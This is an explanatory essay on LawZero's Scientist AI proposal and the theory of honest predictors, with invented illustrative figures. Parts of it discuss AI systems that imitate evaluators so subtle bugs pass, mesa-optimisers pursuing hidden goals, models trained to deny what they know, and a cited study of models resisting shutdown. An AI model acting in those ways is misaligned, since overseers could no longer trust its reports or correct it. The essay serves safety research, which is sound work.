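Letting auditable code choose the forecast is useful only if the predictor behind the code is honest. The most developed plan for building an honest predictor is the Scientist AI, from LawZero, a Montreal non-profit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded in 2025. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) described the idea without equations in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They wanted a system that could help scientists, check AI agents' actions in advance, and help researchers build more capable AI safely. In July 2026, Bengio and colleagues turned the idea into a formal specification. Much of it consists of requirements that state what a part of the system must achieve but not how to build it.

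This example follows one claim, that zinc lozenges shorten colds, through the specification, from the text people wrote to the answer a user sees. The sources and figures are invented.

### Three pillars of agency

Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, in *The Scientist AI*, describe agency as resting on three pillars, each a matter of degree:

- **Affordances** are the actions open to a system. A scale can only display weights, while a language model with internet access can send emails and run code.
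- **Goal-directedness** is having preferences about the world and favouring behaviour that serves them.
- **Intelligence** is the ability to learn, remember and reason.

The proposed predictor would have a great deal of intelligence, few affordances and as little goal-directedness as possible. An intelligent system with no affordances can't affect anything, even if it has goals. If it has many affordances but no goals, it has no reason to use them toward any particular outcome.

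They count a system as having a goal if it prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal. A program that sorts medical scans has no goal in this sense if training only rewards it for fitting the evidence, but it does have one if its developers artificially give a particular diagnosis double weight. A chess engine also has a goal, because it prefers winning, even if its search only scores board positions. The test is therefore broader than asking whether training selected a system's outputs for their effects on the world.

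Limiting a predictor's affordances restricts its influence less than it seems to. A shop's scale only displays weights, but customers pay according to what it shows. If hospitals act on a predictor's probabilities, it can affect patients as much as a system that writes prescriptions, so most of its safety has to come from its lack of goals.

### Rewriting the sources

The first step, which LawZero calls contextualisation, sorts everything in the training data into two kinds of record. A factual record contains a direct measurement, the output of a computer program or a proven result. Anything else becomes a record of which source said it, where and when.

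| Source | Record in the training data | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Lozenge maker's website: "Zinc shortens colds" | The maker's website claimed in March 2025 that zinc shortens colds | Someone's claim |
| Doctor's newspaper column: "Zinc does nothing for a cold" | The doctor claimed in a May 2025 column that zinc does nothing for a cold | Someone's claim |
| Forum post: "Just take zinc!" | A forum user wrote "Just take zinc!" in June 2025 | An utterance that makes no claim |
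| Trial data: patient 14, five days | Patient 14's symptoms lasted five days | Factual |

A record that the maker made a claim is true even if the claim is false. Fornasiere and colleagues imagine an internet flooded with pages saying that the Earth is flat. Training an ordinary language model on those pages would make it more likely to repeat the claim, while a predictor trained on the rewritten records would mostly learn about the people who make it. The rewriting is also meant to stop the predictor from picking up human aims, since it has to explain why the maker wrote an advertisement rather than continue it in the maker's voice.

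This step exists only as a list of requirements, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that they have no finished algorithm for it. One of their examples of a verified fact is "The Earth orbits the Sun", which is neither a single measurement nor a mathematical proof. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* also treats the statement that smoking increases the risk of lung cancer as factual. It isn't obvious how an algorithm should determine that these questions are settled and the one about zinc isn't. The specification calls for recording a statement as a claim when its status is in doubt. Mistaking a fact for a claim is the safer error, because the predictor can still infer that the claim is true, but it has no basis for rejecting a falsehood recorded as fact.

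### The truth of the claim as a hidden variable

After the rewriting, no record contains the answer to whether zinc shortens colds. The predictor treats the answer as a hidden variable, which nobody observed directly but which helps explain what people did observe. If zinc works, trials are more likely to have good results and doctors are more likely to recommend it.

Suppose the predictor starts at even odds and the sources are independent of each other. The maker would advertise zinc whether or not it worked, so the website changes nothing, and a thousand copies of it would change nothing either. The doctor is half as likely to dismiss zinc if it works, which halves the odds. The trial's results are three times as likely if zinc works, which triples them:

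odds = 1 × 1 × ½ × 3 = 1.5, or a probability of 60%.

The trial counts for this much only if the predictor can take its data at face value. Suppose genuine trials give results this good 60% of the time if zinc works and 20% of the time if it doesn't, but a fifth of all such data files are fakes that always look good. The file is then only 1.9 times as likely if zinc works as if it doesn't, and the answer falls to 49%. Recording the trial data as a measurement rather than as somebody's claim can therefore change the answer by 11 percentage points.

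### What the predictor has to match

The full design would do this for an enormous number of statements at once. It begins with a prior, which gives a starting probability to every causal model. A causal model is a program that says how each fact depends on others, and the intended prior favours shorter programs. Updating the prior on all the records gives the Bayesian posterior:

P_n(y | x) = P_0(y | x, D_n).

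Here P_0 is the prior, D_n is the set of n records, y is the statement in question and x is any context the user adds, such as "the patient is over 65".

Nobody can calculate the posterior exactly, so a neural network learns to approximate it. The specification requires a training objective that is zero if the network matches the posterior on every question and positive otherwise, but it doesn't prescribe a particular formula.

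Bengio and colleagues call a predictor honest if it is "calibrated, fair, and non-strategic", by which they mean that its answers depend only on the prior, the data and the range of models it considers, and not on any preference about their effects. An honest predictor can therefore be wrong. If zinc does nothing for colds, 60% is still the honest answer given these records.

This definition compares the answer with what an ideal reasoner would conclude from the same data, rather than with a belief inside the network. That makes honesty easier to define but no easier to check, because nobody can calculate the ideal answer to most interesting questions. Honesty also depends on the prior. A predictor that initially gave zinc a 31% chance instead of 50% would reach 40% after reading the same records, and it would be just as honest.

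### The Explainer

The network can answer at once, or it can take longer and use the Explainer, a second model that proposes hidden facts relevant to the question. Suppose the quick answer for zinc is 70%. The Explainer then suggests that patients in the trial could taste which lozenges contained zinc. This matters because people who know they are getting a treatment may report feeling better. The predictor thinks there is a 50% chance that they could taste it. It gives zinc a 40% chance of working if they could and an 80% chance if they couldn't, so its slower answer is

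0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 80% = 60%.

A real system would average over several sets of suggestions. It could also show them to the user, so a doctor would see how much depends on the taste of the lozenges. The gap between 70% and 60% is also useful, because training works by removing such inconsistencies.

During training, whenever a record says that A claimed x, the Explainer must offer "x is true" as one possible explanation for the claim, alongside others such as "A sells zinc". The predictor thus gets practice in judging whether claims are true, even on subjects where nobody has measured anything.

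Fornasiere and colleagues argue that this second model needn't be trustworthy, since it only suggests what to consider and the predictor supplies every probability. That holds for a perfectly consistent predictor, which would reach 60% whatever the Explainer brought up. But a real network will be inconsistent in places, so an Explainer that kept raising doubts about one side's evidence might bias the answer.

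### Training that ignores consequences

The main safeguard against hidden goals is consequence-invariant training. Bengio and colleagues require that the training objective, the rule for updating the network and the rule for choosing between saved versions never favour or penalise a predictor because of the actual, predicted or desired effects of deploying its answers.

| Training step | Allowed? |
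|---|---|
| Penalise the predictor for fitting the trial data badly | Yes |
| Teach it to predict how a published forecast would affect lozenge sales | Yes |
| Add next year's sales figures to the data for a later training run | Yes |
| Reward answers that readers like | No |
| Keep the version whose answers led to the fewest hospital visits | No |

As the last row shows, the rule forbids selecting a predictor even for its good effects. If exaggerating the benefits of zinc kept people out of hospital, such selection would favour predictors that exaggerate.

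There is also a mathematical version. Imagine relabelling the possible futures in a way that leaves the past and all the prior probabilities unchanged. For example, suppose the data give two lozenge makers identical prospects, and swap the makers in every possible future. Let σ stand for the swap, and σQ for predictor Q with the swap applied to its questions. Training is consequence-invariant if, for every relabelling of this kind,

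probability of moving from σQ_old to σQ_new = probability of moving from Q_old to Q_new.

The training objective must also give Q and σQ the same score. An objective that rewarded predictors for enriching the first maker would violate this requirement, because if Q earned the reward, σQ, the same predictor with the makers swapped, would lose it.

The test has limits. If the data give one maker better prospects, swapping the makers changes the probabilities, so the rule doesn't cover that swap. Bengio and colleagues add that the mathematical requirement is hard to verify from a system's behaviour, and that its exact relationship to the rule in words needs more work. Nor does either version guarantee that the finished predictor has no preferences, since it could acquire some by accident. (They prove a bound on the chance of a dangerous accident, under further assumptions.)

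### The check before release

Before the system publishes the 60%, ordinary code queries the predictor twice more, once assuming the system publishes this answer and once assuming it publishes nothing. Each query returns the probability of a harm that the designers specified. The code converts each probability p into log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). If publishing would raise the log-odds by a set amount or more, the system returns "noprediction" instead.

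Suppose the harm is that somebody with pneumonia takes zinc instead of seeing a doctor. If the chance of this is 1% without the answer and 1.1% with it, the log-odds rise by about 0.1. With a threshold of 0.2, the system publishes the answer. LawZero gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The predictor assigns a 55% chance to the steps working, and a 30% chance to harm if it gives that answer. If the chance of harm without an answer were 0.1%, the log-odds would rise by about 6, and the system would withhold the answer.

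Small increases in risk can accumulate. If 50 answers each raised the log-odds of harm by 0.1 and the increases added up, a 1% chance of harm would rise above 50%. Bengio and colleagues therefore set a second limit for the whole period of use, but they leave open how to divide it among individual answers. The comparison also assumes that silence is safe, which is doubtful if someone is asking whether chest pain needs an ambulance.

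The designers still have to say what counts as harm. Bengio and colleagues concede that writing a definition that holds up under heavy optimisation might amount to solving the alignment problem. They argue that their definition doesn't have to be perfect, because it affects only the check and not the predictor's training.

### What LawZero has built

LawZero has not yet demonstrated a complete Scientist AI. It plans to show its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published in November 2026. The first use will be as a guardrail, which estimates how likely another AI's next action is to cause harm and blocks the action if the risk is too high.

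LawZero (2026) announced in July that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing for training and testing the core components. In September, the Canadian and German governments provided the organisation with C$300 million, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*.

Besides the algorithm for rewriting sources, LawZero needs a way to make the predictor answer accurately when asked what would happen if it published a given number. Fornasiere and colleagues call this an open problem. The specification also rules out starting from an existing language model, because such models have already learned from text that nobody rewrote. Bengio and colleagues say that experiments with converted language models could still provide evidence. A converted model might show that the method improves accuracy, but their safety argument wouldn't apply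 to it.

### Claims that may be neither true nor false

Some philosophers think that moral claims express attitudes and can't be true or false. If they are right, "Doctors ought to recommend zinc" has no truth value for the predictor to estimate. Bengio and colleagues reply that the training data would record only that a certain person made the claim, and everyone can agree on whether that happened. The researchers limit their guarantees to claims with a definite truth value.

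This solves the problem for the data but not for the user, who may still want to know what doctors ought to do. It is also hard to reconcile with the Explainer's rule that "x is true" must be a possible explanation for any claim that x. The algorithm, which has not been written, would have to determine which claims can be true.

Users can avoid part of the difficulty by asking a narrower question that has an answer, such as whether most patients would pay $20 to be well a day sooner. LawZero notes that the predictor could also estimate whether an action would violate a given moral principle, without caring about the principle. The original claim would also be clearer if narrowed, because "shortens colds" could mean by an hour or by three days. The specification requires the predictor to express such ambiguity as uncertainty.

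### From science to informal subjects

Most directly recorded facts come from science, mathematics and computing. In other areas, nearly all the data are claims. A predictor might learn to separate truth from opinion only where it has measurements. It might then repeat opinion on questions nobody can settle by measurement, such as whether a patient stopped taking her tablets because she distrusted her doctor.

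Bengio and colleagues offer two reasons for optimism. The first is that the Explainer's rule gives the predictor practice on every subject in which people make claims. The second is that a single fact can explain many records. If zinc works, that helps explain trial results, doctors' advice and repeat purchases in several countries, whereas explaining one statement as a separate event does not help explain the others.

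The second reason is weaker than it looks, because a widely shared belief can also explain many records at once. If most doctors believe in zinc, they will recommend it and their patients will buy it, whether or not it works. Only evidence such as the trial can distinguish between the two explanations, and informal subjects have little of it. Bengio and colleagues treat the matter as an assumption to test, and suggest asking the same question in different words and languages, and comparing the answers to "x is true" and "someone claimed x". These tests could expose a predictor that confuses the two, but they would be least conclusive on subjects where nobody knows the right answer.

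### Learning about causes without experimenting

*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a blog post criticising the 2025 proposal, argues that a system can't learn what causes what from correlations alone, and must either act or make causal assumptions. For example, people who take zinc might recover sooner because they also rest more. A reader replied that useful assumptions are easy to find, for instance that causes generally come before effects and that what people say about causes is usually right. The critic answered that a system relying on these would be indexing human knowledge rather than doing science.

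The critic's point applies to a system that sees only correlations, but the training data can include experiments that people have run. A trial that gives zinc to patients at random deals with the problem of rest, whoever ran it. The main drawback is that the predictor won't look for the experiment it needs. If two theories fit the data equally well, it only averages over them, as Fornasiere and colleagues explain. People would have to ask it which experiment would be most informative, which in the zinc example might be a trial with lozenges that all taste the same.

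### A predictor inside an agent

In an April 2026 interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, Bengio explained how to turn the predictor into an agent. For each possible action, a program uses the predictor to estimate how likely the action is to achieve the user's goal while also meeting a safety goal. The program can then choose actions based on these estimates.

Suppose a pharmacy uses the predictor in this way to choose what its chatbot tells customers.

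| Message | Chance of a sale | Chance of misleading the customer |
|---|---|---|
| "There is a 60% chance that it works" | 20% | 2% |
| "Doctors swear by it" | 45% | 70% |

If the program chooses only by sales, it sends the second message, even though the predictor has been honest about everything. If it also rejects any message with more than a 5% chance of misleading the customer, it sends the first. The honesty of the whole system therefore depends on a rule outside the predictor.

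Bengio and colleagues accept that a system built around the predictor can be an agent. As with the choice of forecast, their defence is that people can inspect the code that contains the system's goals. But a search for the best message can select messages that the predictor has misjudged. If the predictor wrongly rates one misleading message in a thousand as harmless, a program that considers 10,000 misleading messages will find about ten that pass the check. If misleading messages sell better, it will probably send one of them.

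Bengio told Wiblin that the mathematics behind the predictor's safety can be extended to agents, but the published argument doesn't do this. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes agents as a subject of current research and says that the argument does not by itself cover larger agentic systems built on the predictor.

The predictor could be combined with an agent more modestly, as a guardrail. Another company's AI would propose an action, and the predictor would only estimate the chance of harm. But TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* reports that Bengio said the guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. LawZero would therefore have to keep up with the leading companies even if it never built an agent.

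### Would competition leave room for it?

The critical blog post predicts that a system barred from exploring will always trail systems free to explore. Bengio thinks his design might be more capable, because its training concentrates on understanding what is true. Wiblin doubted this, since companies would presumably be investing in the idea if it were so promising. Bengio answered that companies didn't really understand it, because he hadn't yet published the mathematics, and that fierce competition kept them focused on small improvements to their current methods.

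The mathematics has been public since July 2026, but the second obstacle remains. Wiblin pointed out that a leading company that moved a fifth of its staff to the project would fall behind its main rival if the project failed. A company already behind might have more reason to take that risk. Training a version to match the largest commercial models would also require billions of dollars, far more than LawZero has received.

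Bengio compares the race between developers to a prisoner's dilemma, like the one the two travel companies face. He therefore wants countries to agree to develop advanced AI safely, share its benefits and not use it to dominate each other. He answers the objection that the Scientist AI may arrive too late by arguing that even a 1% chance of catastrophe justifies trying. This is a good reason to fund the work, but it doesn't make the work more likely to finish in time.

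Companies resist a guardrail less than a complete replacement because they can add one and keep their agents. Whether a company would buy one depends on who is harmed when its agent misbehaves. A bank whose agent moves the bank's own money has an obvious reason to pay for an honest estimate of the risks. A travel company that earns commission on expensive flights has no such reason to buy a guardrail that stops its chatbot from misleading travellers, unless its customers demand one or the law requires it.

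## Can training be relied on to produce such a predictor?

LawZero's specification describes the predictor that training should produce. But training starts from a network with random parameters and adjusts them until the answers score well, and many different networks could score equally well. One might underestimate harm in the cases where that matters. Another might report what experts would say instead of what is true.

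Two theoretical papers of 2026 address these possibilities and seem to reach opposite conclusions. Bengio and colleagues derive an upper limit on the chance that training yields a dangerous predictor. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove that a broad class of training methods can't guarantee an honest system. (Francis Rhys Ward is an author of both papers.)

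### A limit on the chance of a dangerous predictor

Suppose a company uses the predictor as a guardrail that blocks a mental-health chatbot's riskiest replies. The guardrail is meant to keep the chatbot from gradually making a hundred healthy users seriously ill.

A predictor counts as dangerous if deploying it with its guardrail raises the log-odds of this harm, compared with a system that never answers, by more than a limit the designers chose. The increase is what an ideal reasoner would expect from the training data, so a hazard with no sign in the data doesn't count.

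Theorem 5.26 groups predictors into bands by their training loss, which measures how far their answers are from the ideal ones. It then uses two quantities:

- **R_shell** is the share of dangerous predictors among untrained, randomly initialised networks, in whichever band has the highest share.
- **C_bad** is the largest factor by which training can multiply the dangerous share within any band.

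At every step of training, the chance of having a dangerous predictor is at most C_bad × R_shell. In the invented example below, C_bad is 50.

| Training loss | Dangerous before training | Upper limit after training | Share of training runs that end here |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1 in a million | 50 in a million | 10% |
| Medium | 2 in a million | 100 in a million | 30% |
| Low | 4 in a million | 200 in a million | 60% |

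R_shell is 4 in a million, so the theorem's limit is 200 in a million, or 1 in 5,000. The overall chance is at most the average of the limits in the third column, weighted by the last column. That average is 155 in a million. The proof is essentially that an average can't exceed its highest entry. If C_bad were 250,000, the theorem's limit would be 100% and therefore uninformative.

### Why both numbers might be small

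Bengio and colleagues expect R_shell to be small because the harms they consider require many coordinated mistakes. In their version of the chatbot example, the guardrail has to misjudge 100 critical replies to each of 100 users. If 1% of the predictors in a band make any given one of these mistakes, and the mistakes are independent, the share that makes all of them is 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. Bengio's *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* compares this to winning the board game Go by playing at random. If one move in 100 is good and a player needs about 100 good moves, the probability of winning is 10⁻²⁰⁰.

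The paper treats the mistakes as independent only to give a sense of scale, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. In a neural network, one flaw can cause many mistakes. If one predictor in a million had a flaw that made it overlook slow psychological harm, that flaw might cause all 10,000 mistakes. R_shell would then be at least about one in a million, which is far larger than 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

The Go analogy also shows why rarity alone gives little protection. Random play would almost never win, but computers play Go extremely well because their training rewarded winning. The risk therefore depends on whether anything in training favours dangerous predictors over harmless ones with the same loss, which C_bad measures. Bengio and colleagues expect C_bad to be small because consequence-invariant training never rewards a predictor for the effects of its answers. Training could then favour dangerous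 predictors only by accident, for example if they happened to have unusual gradients, the signals that training uses to adjust a network. The paper proposes testing whether gradients can distinguish dangerous predictors from others with the same loss.

An appendix gives a more detailed limit on the dangerous share of a band:

exp(K + K₀ + log N − dΨ).

K measures how much training accidentally favours dangerous predictors, and K₀ how much random initialisation does. N is the number of patterns of mistakes that would cause the harm. Predictors in the band can differ in roughly d ways, and Ψ measures how strongly each of these makes a harmful pattern less likely.

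Suppose, again with invented figures, that the first three terms add up to 30,000 and d is a billion. If Ψ is 0.001, the limit is e⁻⁹⁷⁰⁰⁰⁰, which is effectively zero. If Ψ is 0.00001, the exponent is +20,000 and the limit is too large to be useful. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the protection can fail if the harmful mistakes barely affect the loss. The specification therefore requires training to give questions about safety a minimum weight, so that mistakes on them show up in the loss.

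### Which steps are proved

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| The chance of a dangerous predictor is at most C_bad × R_shell | Proved, provided that C_bad is finite |
| The ideal reasoner has no preference between futures that its prior can't tell apart | Proved |
| R_shell is small | Argued, from the need for coordinated mistakes |
| C_bad is small | Argued, from consequence-invariant training |
| The ideal reasoner would make a safe guardrail | Assumed |
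| With enough computing power, the predictor approaches the ideal reasoner | Assumed |

The first row is simple arithmetic, so the strength of the safety case depends on the others. Nobody can calculate R_shell or C_bad directly. Researchers could refute the claim that R_shell is small by finding many dangerous predictors in one narrow band, but failing to find any wouldn't confirm it. The search would also be hard in the bands that matter most, because R_shell concerns untrained networks, and practically none of them are as accurate as a trained one. Bengio and colleagues suggest sampling these rare cases with methods from statistical physics.

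For readers who doubt the argument about C_bad, the paper offers a simpler result that depends only on the last two rows. A predictor that matched the ideal reasoner would be as safe as the ideal reasoner. But real predictors will always fall somewhat short of the ideal, and this result does not show that they are safe.

The theorem is also of little use where a single mistake is enough to cause harm, such as releasing one recipe for a toxin. It doesn't cover harm from people who misuse an honest predictor, from honest errors caused by a lack of data, or from several predictors interacting.

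### Learning the truth or learning the examiner

A predictor can also be dishonest without bringing about any such disaster. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine a model that predicts what security cameras will show. Some plans would involve tampering with the cameras so that they show happy people whatever is happening. The model may in some sense know about the tampering, although the pictures look fine. Eliciting latent knowledge means training a system to report what it knows about things the person asking can't observe.

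Friedl and colleagues use a simpler example, an AI system that learns to judge whether computer programs are correct. A human engineer labels the training examples. The system could learn to recognise correct programs or to predict what the engineer would say.

| Program | System that reports the truth | System that imitates the engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Works properly | "Correct" | "Correct" |
| Has an obvious bug | "Incorrect" | "Incorrect" |
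| Has a bug too subtle for the engineer | "Incorrect" | "Correct" |

If the training examples are all like those in the top two rows, the engineer's labels are correct and both systems get full marks. The systems differ only on programs with subtle bugs, where people would most want help. Friedl and colleagues call the imitator an "evaluation simulator".

### The impossibility theorems

According to Theorem 5.1, if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, meaning mistakes the system can predict, then every robustly capable system is dishonest and simulates the evaluator. A robustly capable system is one that gives the best-scoring answers however the circumstances shift. Suppose the engineer approves 70% of programs with a certain subtle bug that the system can recognise. For these programs, answering "correct" earns the reward 70% of the time, while the true answer earns it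 30% of the time. Random mistakes needn't have this effect. If the engineer mislabels 10% of all programs at random, the true answer still earns the reward 90% of the time.

The theorem has two technical conditions. The best answers must depend on how likely the various facts are, and an answer must not affect anything else that influences its own score. A forecast that depositors read before a bank fails wouldn't meet the second condition.

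Theorem 5.2 covers an evaluator who makes no mistakes during training but would make some on other questions. If the training method is indifferent between all systems that are robustly capable on the training questions, it may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest system. "Indifferent" means that, for all the developers know, the method could produce either one. The proof compares the goal of giving true answers with the goal of matching the evaluator. Both goals have the same best answers throughout training, so the rewards can't determine which goal the system learns.

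The conclusion follows almost immediately from that definition of indifference. The theorem is still useful because it shows that perfect feedback during training isn't enough. But it doesn't establish how likely the bad outcome is. It would hold whether a method produced an evaluation simulator in half of its runs or in one out of a trillion.

Friedl and colleagues say their results also apply to non-agentic systems, including the Scientist AI, though they give no separate proof. The claim is plausible, since the ambiguity concerns which answers score well, and a system can learn the wrong answers without having goals. The systems they study give one best answer while LawZero's would give probabilities, but this doesn't remove the ambiguity. A system that learned from the engineer's labels under a proper scoring rule would give the programs with the subtle bug a 70% chance of being correct.

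### Do the results conflict?

A training method could have at most a 1-in-5,000 chance of producing a dangerous predictor and still not guarantee an honest one. A predictor can also be dishonest without being dangerous. For example, one that repeated most doctors' opinion of zinc lozenges, whatever the evidence, would be dishonest but probably not dangerous.

The papers also make different assumptions about training. Friedl and colleagues consider methods that reward a system only for its answers and can't distinguish honesty from imitation. The Scientist AI specification requires a training loss that is zero only if the predictor gives the ideal answer to every question. An evaluation simulator would have a higher loss, so training that met this requirement would distinguish it from the ideal predictor, and Theorem 5.2 wouldn't apply.

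Whether anyone can build training that meets the requirement is an open question. Nobody knows the ideal answers, so a real program has to estimate the loss from the records and from whether the predictor's answers are consistent with each other. If an honest predictor and an imitator do equally well on both measures, the program does not favour either one.

The impossibility theorems also give a reason to doubt that R_shell is small. Suppose the predictor acts as a guardrail for an AI that writes code, and has learned to report what a human reviewer would say. If that AI starts writing malicious programs that a reviewer would miss, the guardrail will let them all through. It will make thousands of mistakes that all help the AI's plan, although the guardrail has no plan of its own. This way of judging code is simple and may be fairly common among accurate predictors. Bengio and colleagues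 agree that a systematic change in what the predictor's answers mean could be dangerous, but they expect changes that serve a particular harm to be rare.

### Can hidden facts break the tie?

Bengio and colleagues expect honesty instead of imitation mainly because the predictor treats the truth of each claim as a hidden variable, whose probability has to fit with everything else. In the code example, suppose the predictor gives a program a 95% chance of being correct, because engineers would approve it. It also gives the program a 30% chance of producing a wrong result when someone enters a date in February. A correct program never produces a wrong result, so the two probabilities should add up to at most 100%, but they add up to 125%. Training penalises this inconsistency. The predictor can't easily remove it by ignoring the bug, because test runs provide factual records of what programs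 do.

So hidden variables can break the tie when someone has measured a claim's consequences. They help less with motives, as with the patient who stopped taking her tablets. Test runs can reveal a security hole, but not whether the programmer left it on purpose.

Another possible tie-breaker is simplicity. Bengio and colleagues expect that a word with a hidden second meaning would need a longer description, because that meaning would have to fit paraphrases, translations and arguments in many contexts. But simplicity can also favour the imitator. Imitating an engineer who looks for familiar kinds of bugs may take much less computation than finding every bug in a large program.

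The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* considers such cases. One proposal was to reward a system whose answers change when its internal state changes, since a system that imitates a person's answers might ignore most of what it knows. But an imitator could use its internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among stories that a person would find plausible. Its answers would then vary without becoming more honest. This trick is also much simpler and faster than reporting the truth in cases where ordinary imitation is.

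### What the Scientist AI's designers concede

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't fully solved the problem of latent knowledge. The network might contain knowledge that it can't express in words, which would never appear in its explanations. They argue that safety doesn't require a full solution, because such knowledge is dangerous only if it leads to coordinated mistakes, which the theorem on dangerous predictors covers.

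In his talk, Bengio described a more modest kind of honesty, in which the predictor answers "true", "false" or "unknown". He argued that with enough data and computing power, people could trust its confident answers, and at worst it would answer "unknown" to a question whose answer it had learned. A guardrail can treat "unknown" as a reason to block an action. Future harm is usually uncertain, so the question put to the predictor would instead be whether the ideal probability of harm is below, say, 1%, which has a definite answer.

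This works only if words keep their meanings. If "safe" has come to mean "a reviewer would call it safe", the predictor will confidently call malicious code safe when it would fool a reviewer, and the guardrail will let it run. When an audience member asked which part of the plan might be hardest, Bengio named this kind of drift and said he couldn't completely rule it out. He suggested comparing how the predictor and a normal language model use words. This might reveal strange meanings, but it could miss a drift from what is true to what people would say, because a normal model learns from what people write.

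### Models that hide what they know

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained language models to act on a fact while denying that they knew it. For example, one model wrote replies that fitted a female user but denied knowing the user's gender. The researchers then tested ways of getting the models to reveal what they knew. The most effective techniques involved writing the opening words of an answer and letting the model continue.

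*Split Personality Training* (2026) adds a second, honest persona to a model. In a test on an Anthropic model deliberately trained to have hidden biases, the persona detected them with 96% accuracy. In many cases it reported the biases even when the conversation was empty apart from an instruction to talk about itself. The researchers acknowledge that the persona partly relies on shortcuts, because another model wrote its training data.

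These results are encouraging because they show that researchers can uncover a secret despite a model's denial. But the researchers were looking for a known secret and could check whether they had found it, whereas the impossibility theorems are about questions whose answers nobody can check.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tries to get past this limit. It trains a model to give answers suited to evaluators of varying quality, then asks it for an answer suited to an ideal evaluator. If the model extends the pattern correctly, it will use knowledge that none of the real evaluators had. But it could instead learn to satisfy the best evaluator in its training data. The training examples can't rule this out, because they contain no ideal evaluator's verdicts on questions that people can't answer.

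### A goal inside the predictor

Training for prediction alone could still produce a network that searches for outputs that serve some goal, and that goal may differ from what training rewarded. *Risks from Learned Optimization* calls such a network a "mesa-optimiser", and Bengio and colleagues call it an inner optimiser. For example, a network's goal might be to be put in charge of approving a company's code. Accurate predictions would serve that goal during training, so the network would give the same answers as an honest predictor and have the same loss. Once in charge, it might approve code that gave it more computing power.

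A more general result from Friedl and colleagues applies here. They prove that if training can't distinguish between two goals and would accept any system that performs well, it may produce a system that pursues the wrong goal in new situations.

It is less clear why a predictor would develop a goal. One reader of the blog post *some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist* summarised it as arguing that the model that best predicts the data is likely to choose its outputs for their consequences, because such systems are more general than collections of rules of thumb. Another reader objected that the post's examples start with an advanced agent locked in a box, whereas real predictors come from fitting a model to past observations. That is a good reason not to assume an agent at the start of training, but it doesn't rule out that training could produce one.

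Fornasiere and colleagues divide the problem in a similar way. A randomly initialised network has no coherent goals, and neither does the ideal reasoner that it is learning to match. The difficulty is to make sure that the network doesn't acquire a goal in between. Bengio and colleagues point to several obstacles that a hidden goal would face:

- The predictor keeps no memory from one question to the next, so it can't keep notes on a plan.
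- The data for each training run are fixed in advance, so influencing future data earns no reward in that run.
- A plan would either show up in the predictor's explanations or make its answers less consistent, which training penalises.

If a network overcame all of these, it would still have to make a long series of coordinated mistakes to cause serious harm. They argue that such networks are rare, whatever causes the mistakes.

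These obstacles would make it harder for a network to pursue a hidden goal, but they may not make this as rare as the calculation for the chatbot suggests. A network that works out which answer best serves its goal doesn't need to record its plan, because it can work out the same plan again for every question. A good predictor must also be able to predict people who plan, so it may already contain much of what planning requires. Both points suggest that a goal could produce thousands of coordinated mistakes more easily than chance could. K and K₀ in the appendix's formula would have to account for this, and the paper gives no measured value for either.

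Recent experiments show that models can act on aims nobody deliberately gave them. The model that collected useless keys in Arghal and colleagues' grids is a mild example. Bengio and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which some leading models resisted shutdown while they had unfinished tasks. But ordinary language models learn to imitate text written by people with goals, and developers then usually reward them for the effects of their answers. The specification forbids both practices, so these experiments are evidence about the training methods LawZero wants to replace.

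A more direct test would train many small predictors on the same rewritten records, half under the specification's rules and half with added rewards for the effects of their answers. Researchers could then compare predictors with equal loss and count how many underestimate harm in a coordinated way. If predictors trained under the rules often did so, that would seriously weaken the case for a small limit.
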